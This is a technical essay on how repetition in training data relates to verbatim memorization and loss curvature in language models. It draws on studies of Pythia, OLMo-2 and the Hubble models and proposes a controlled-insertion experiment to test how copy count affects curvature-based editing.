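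In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) sorted the memorized sequences of the Pythia models into three categories. A sequence is "recited" if it occurs at least six times in the training data. A rarer sequence is "reconstructed" if it follows a simple pattern, such as counting upwards, and "recollected" otherwise. Most memorized sequences were recited at every model size. The recollected share grew from 4.49% in the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 11.34% in the largest (12 billion), so the dilution argument applies to a larger share of what big models memorize.

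When a sequence had more than five copies, the exact count barely helped Prashanth and colleagues predict whether a model had memorized it. This seems to conflict with the results for GPT-Neo, where memorization rises steadily with the number of copies. However, their predictor appears to use the raw count rather than its logarithm, so a few sequences with very high counts could hide a logarithmic trend.

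Text that occurs often on the web also tends to be simple, so the effects of repetition and simplicity are hard to separate in ordinary training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing at random how many times to insert each text. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. More copies led to more memorization, but the same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies lowered the loss measurably, but verbatim recitation became detectable only at 16 copies.

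Memorization depends on how often a passage appears relative to the rest of the data. Average curvature depends on the same ratio, so averaging should reduce curvature least in the directions associated with the passages a model is most likely to recite.

### Copy count against saturation

If the 100 memorized examples in the 1,000-example calculation are all copies of one passage, the average curvature along that passage's direction rises from 0.009 to 0.9. This matches the curvature along the shared direction, so an edit that ranks directions by curvature could no longer separate the two.

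Saturation lowers the average curvature. If the model is so certain of the passage that the curvature on each copy falls 25-fold, the average is 0.036. This is 1/25 of the curvature in the shared direction, but still four times the curvature in the direction of a single unsaturated example.

The 25-fold fall is only an illustration, because certainty itself depends on the number of copies. A small model shows how the two effects can interact. Suppose a two-class classifier stores a passage in one private weight w, and the log-odds of the correct label are z = tw, where t is the length of the output gradient. The passage makes up k of the n training examples, and weight decay adds λw²/2 to the loss. Training settles where the pull of the copies balances the pull of weight decay:

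(k/n) t(1 − p) = λw

Here p is the probability of the correct label. The average curvature of the data along w is (k/n) t²p(1 − p). Substituting the first equation gives λpz. The log-odds z grow only slowly with the number of copies, so the average curvature does too.

| Probability of the correct label | Copies needed (relative) | Factor p(1 − p) on each copy | Average curvature (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
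| 90% | 1 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 99% | 21 | 0.0099 | 2.3 |
| 99.9% | 314 | 0.0010 | 3.5 |

In this model, repetition makes the direction steeper, but 314 times as many copies raise its curvature only 3.5-fold. Real language models have many classes and many weights, they are trained with an optimizer that rescales gradients, and their training usually stops before it fully converges. The table therefore gives a reason to expect that copy count has a weak effect, but it doesn't estimate the size of that effect in real models.

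### When and on which data

Because of saturation, a passage has the most curvature while the model is still learning it. In Pythia this stage comes early. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) found that the loss on recited text had diverged from the loss on other text after only 256 training steps, less than 1% of the run. By step 10,000, Pythia-1B correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in memorized sequences. Passages that recur throughout training therefore have most of the run left to saturate.

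The timing may differ in other settings. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small transformers on artificial grammars. At first, the models' predictions improved on both familiar and unseen strings, and the larger models began to favor the familiar ones only later. Memorization also depends on when passages appear in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorized them. When they inserted passages only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the same number of copies were spread over the whole run. Two passages repeated equally often can therefore differ in curvature at the end of training because the model saw one of them more recently.

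The choice of data to average over matters at least as much. The calculation with 100 copies assumes that the average includes all of them, but Merullo and colleagues' small sample probably missed most of the memorized passages, even any that occurred 1,000 times in training. Heavily repeated text can therefore look flat in their ranking unless the sample contains other text that uses the same directions. Close variants of a template, such as the same web form on different sites, could well use the same directions.

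### Which passages survive the edit

Merullo and colleagues removed near-duplicates from their memorized passages so that a single template would not dominate the results. Each passage therefore counts once in the test, but it may have occurred many times in pretraining. They don't report how often the passages occurred.

Many of the printed samples seem to have occurred often. They include a list of HTML tags allowed in comments, a notice about resetting the browser's zoom, contents pages of video courses and two verses from the Gospel of Matthew. Prashanth and colleagues found that recited text in Pythia consists largely of the same kinds of material: web boilerplate, liturgy and legal text such as software licenses. But they also found legal and liturgical text among the recollected sequences, so we can't infer how often a sample occurred from its genre alone.

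Among the ten randomly chosen samples from the 7B model, the edit left only the verse about the pearl of great price unchanged in the part shown. In the other verse, "the wedding was furnished with guests" became "the wedding hall was filled with guests", which resembles newer translations. This change counts as successful suppression under an exact-match test, although the model may have memorized the new wording too.

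Merullo and colleagues also tried some well-known phrases as prompts, without first checking whether the model had memorized what follows them. The edited 7B model continued the opening of the US Constitution correctly. But when given "Double, double toil and trouble" from *Macbeth*, it repeated "toil and trouble" instead of continuing with "Fire burn and cauldron bubble."

The Constitution may have survived because it occurs more often, but the samples in the table can't establish this, since they show only about 50 characters each and come with no copy counts. The same table has an apparent counterexample: the edited model also lost the standard sentence explaining that "Lorem Ipsum" is dummy text, which is very common on the web. However, that prompt is only two words long and can lead to many continuations, so a small change to the model might be enough to select another one. The edit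 also damaged rare factual relations more, which suggests that frequent content is better protected, but Merullo and colleagues ordered the relations only roughly by frequency, using data from an earlier OLMo model.

### Gradients of repeated text in Pythia

Eichin and colleagues asked why a model needs many copies to memorize some text and only a few to memorize other text. For each model they chose 32 recited sequences, 32 recollected sequences, and 64 controls that the final model could not reproduce. Half of the controls were repeated more than five times in training. At a series of checkpoints, they simulated a training step on the chosen sequences together with 1,024 others. They then divided the change in each sequence's loss among the sources of the weight update. Each source's contribution depends on the length of the sequence's loss gradient (its sensitivity), the size of the update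 from that source, and the cosine of the angle between the gradient and that update (their alignment).

The table summarizes their results for Pythia-1B after the first phase of training.

| | Recited | Recollected | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the sequence's own update | 0.3 to 0.4 | About 0.25 | About 0.18 |
| Alignment with updates from other data | Increasingly negative | Near zero | Near zero |
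| Sensitivity | Highest | Lower | Lower |
| Size of the sequence's own update | Smallest | Larger | Larger |

They conclude that training on other data constantly overwrites recited text, so the model needs repeated copies to restore it. In their account, recollected text lies in a part of weight space that other updates leave mostly unchanged.

The near-zero alignment of recollected text is weak evidence for the idea of private directions. The controls also had alignments near zero, and the gradients of the many sequences in a batch can cancel even where their curvature adds up.

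Repetition itself may cause the negative alignment of recited text. If hundreds of copies of a passage pull the weights towards it, then near a minimum, other data and weight decay must together pull them away by the same amount. For a passage with only two or three copies, this opposing pull is almost zero.

Alignment with a sequence's own update is harder to interpret as a sign of memorization. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, this cosine would be 1 for every sequence, memorized or not, because the update follows the gradient. It is lower here mainly because Pythia's optimizer, AdamW, divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size. Differences between the groups therefore partly reflect how their gradients are spread over the weights.

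The last two rows of the table are more informative about curvature. Recited text had the highest sensitivity but the smallest updates after AdamW's rescaling, so its gradients must fall more heavily on weights where gradients are usually large. For example, suppose gradients typically have size 1 at one weight and 0.1 at another. A sequence with gradient (2, 0) has a sensitivity of 2 and a rescaled update of size 2, while a sequence with gradient (0, 1) has a sensitivity of 1 and a rescaled update of size 10. Eichin and colleagues estimated the usual gradient size from 256 other sequences, so the recited passages did not affect that estimate.

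Weights with large typical gradients also tend to have high average curvature, although typical gradient size is calculated from the actual next tokens and so corresponds to the empirical Fisher. This suggests that repeated text relies on relatively high-curvature parts of the network, as the dilution argument predicts but contrary to what the edit's success would suggest. But the comparison covers the whole network, so it could reflect differences between layers. The memorized sequences were most sensitive to changes in Pythia's lower layers, while Merullo and colleagues ranked directions within single matrices and edited layers well above the middle of OLMo-2. The comparison also concerns individual weights, and a high-curvature weight can be part of many low-curvature directions.

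Recited sequences also had gradients that aligned with one another throughout training, which conflicts with the premise that each memorized example uses its own direction. Until about step 20,000, the overlap came mostly from attention heads in the lower layers. Setting the weights of one head in the first layer of Pythia-1B to zero left only 6 of 64 memorized sequences extractable (5 recited and 1 recollected). Loss on the controls rose by about 0.25, a 28% increase in perplexity, so the head also matters for other text. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more. Passages may share a mechanism for retrieving text while their particular words are stored in separate directions. An edit restricted to MLP layers, like the one by Merullo and colleagues, would then leave the shared mechanism unchanged.

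### Frequency and curvature in fine-tuning

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, presented at ICML in 2026, found that material Pythia-70M saw more often ended up with a more sharply curved loss, along at least one direction. This suggests that saturation does not always outweigh repetition. The model trained on a mixture of fine-tuning and pretraining data, and then on pretraining data alone, which tends to undo the fine-tuning. The share of fine-tuning data in the mixture, which the paper calls concentration, varied between runs.

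For a weight change d during the second phase, the change in the fine-tuning loss is approximately

gᵀd + ½dᵀHd

where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of that loss. If d is at right angles to g, the first term is zero, but a value of 0.02 for dᵀHd still raises the loss by 0.01. The curvature term became more important as concentration rose, because the loss became sharper along the direction of the second-phase updates. Curvature can therefore erase what the model learned in fine-tuning even when the gradients of the two kinds of data don't conflict. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) applies the same expansion to the reverse case, in which fine-tuning damages what a model learned in pretraining. It cautions that low curvature guarantees nothing about weight changes too large for the approximation.

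A higher concentration would increase the fine-tuning data's contribution to the curvature of the average loss along this direction for two reasons: these data would make up more of the average, and their own loss would be sharper. Pretraining data also move the weights along this steep direction, so it isn't specific to the fine-tuning data. However, Pythia-70M is a very small model, and concentration is the frequency of a whole distribution of text rather than of one passage. A model can keep learning from varied examples long after it would have stopped learning from identical copies.

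### Inserting passages at controlled counts

None of these studies measured where a passage with a known number of copies falls in the curvature spectrum. The Hubble models make this measurement practical, because Wei and colleagues released the checkpoints, the training data and the number of times each passage was inserted. Passages with a count of zero provide a baseline of similar text that the model was not trained on. Hubble also includes models trained without any insertions.

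This second control matters because some text may use flat directions whether or not it is repeated. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) makes a similar comparison for image generation. It compares a diffusion model trained with 64 CIFAR-10 images repeated between 2 and 800 times with a model trained on the same images without duplicates. About a third of the first model's generated images were copies of those 64. The comparison separates the effect of repetition from any peculiarity of the images, but it doesn't measure weight curvature.

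For language models, the experiment could run as follows:

1. Compute the curvature directions of each MLP matrix from a general sample that contains none of the inserted passages, with corrected eigenvalues rather than K-FAC's products.
2. Compute them again with every passage included in proportion to its frequency in training. Random sampling won't achieve this. In a sample of 20 million tokens from a corpus of 100 billion, even a passage with 256 copies would appear only about 0.05 times on average, so the experimenter has to add its contribution with the right weight.
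3. For each passage, record what share of its own curvature falls in each part of the two spectra. Record the total curvature and the probabilities of its tokens separately, so that saturation doesn't distort the shares.
4. Repeat the measurements at several checkpoints, including those of the models that saw the passages only early or only late in training.
5. Delete the flattest directions under each ranking, match the edited models on perplexity, and compare how many passages survive at each count. Only passages that the original model recited should enter this comparison.

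If frequently repeated passages rank low in the first spectrum and much higher in the second, their own copies make their directions steep, and the edit works on them only because the sample leaves them out. If they rank low in both despite many copies, saturation is the likely reason, and the recorded token probabilities would confirm it. If they already rank high in the first spectrum, the model recites them using directions that ordinary text also uses. Deleting flat directions should then leave recitation intact, unless it also depends on a small component specific to those passages.

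The highest count, 256 copies in 100 billion tokens, is equivalent to about 10,000 copies in OLMo-2's training data. Some web boilerplate probably occurs more often than that, and testing text that common would require new models with higher counts.
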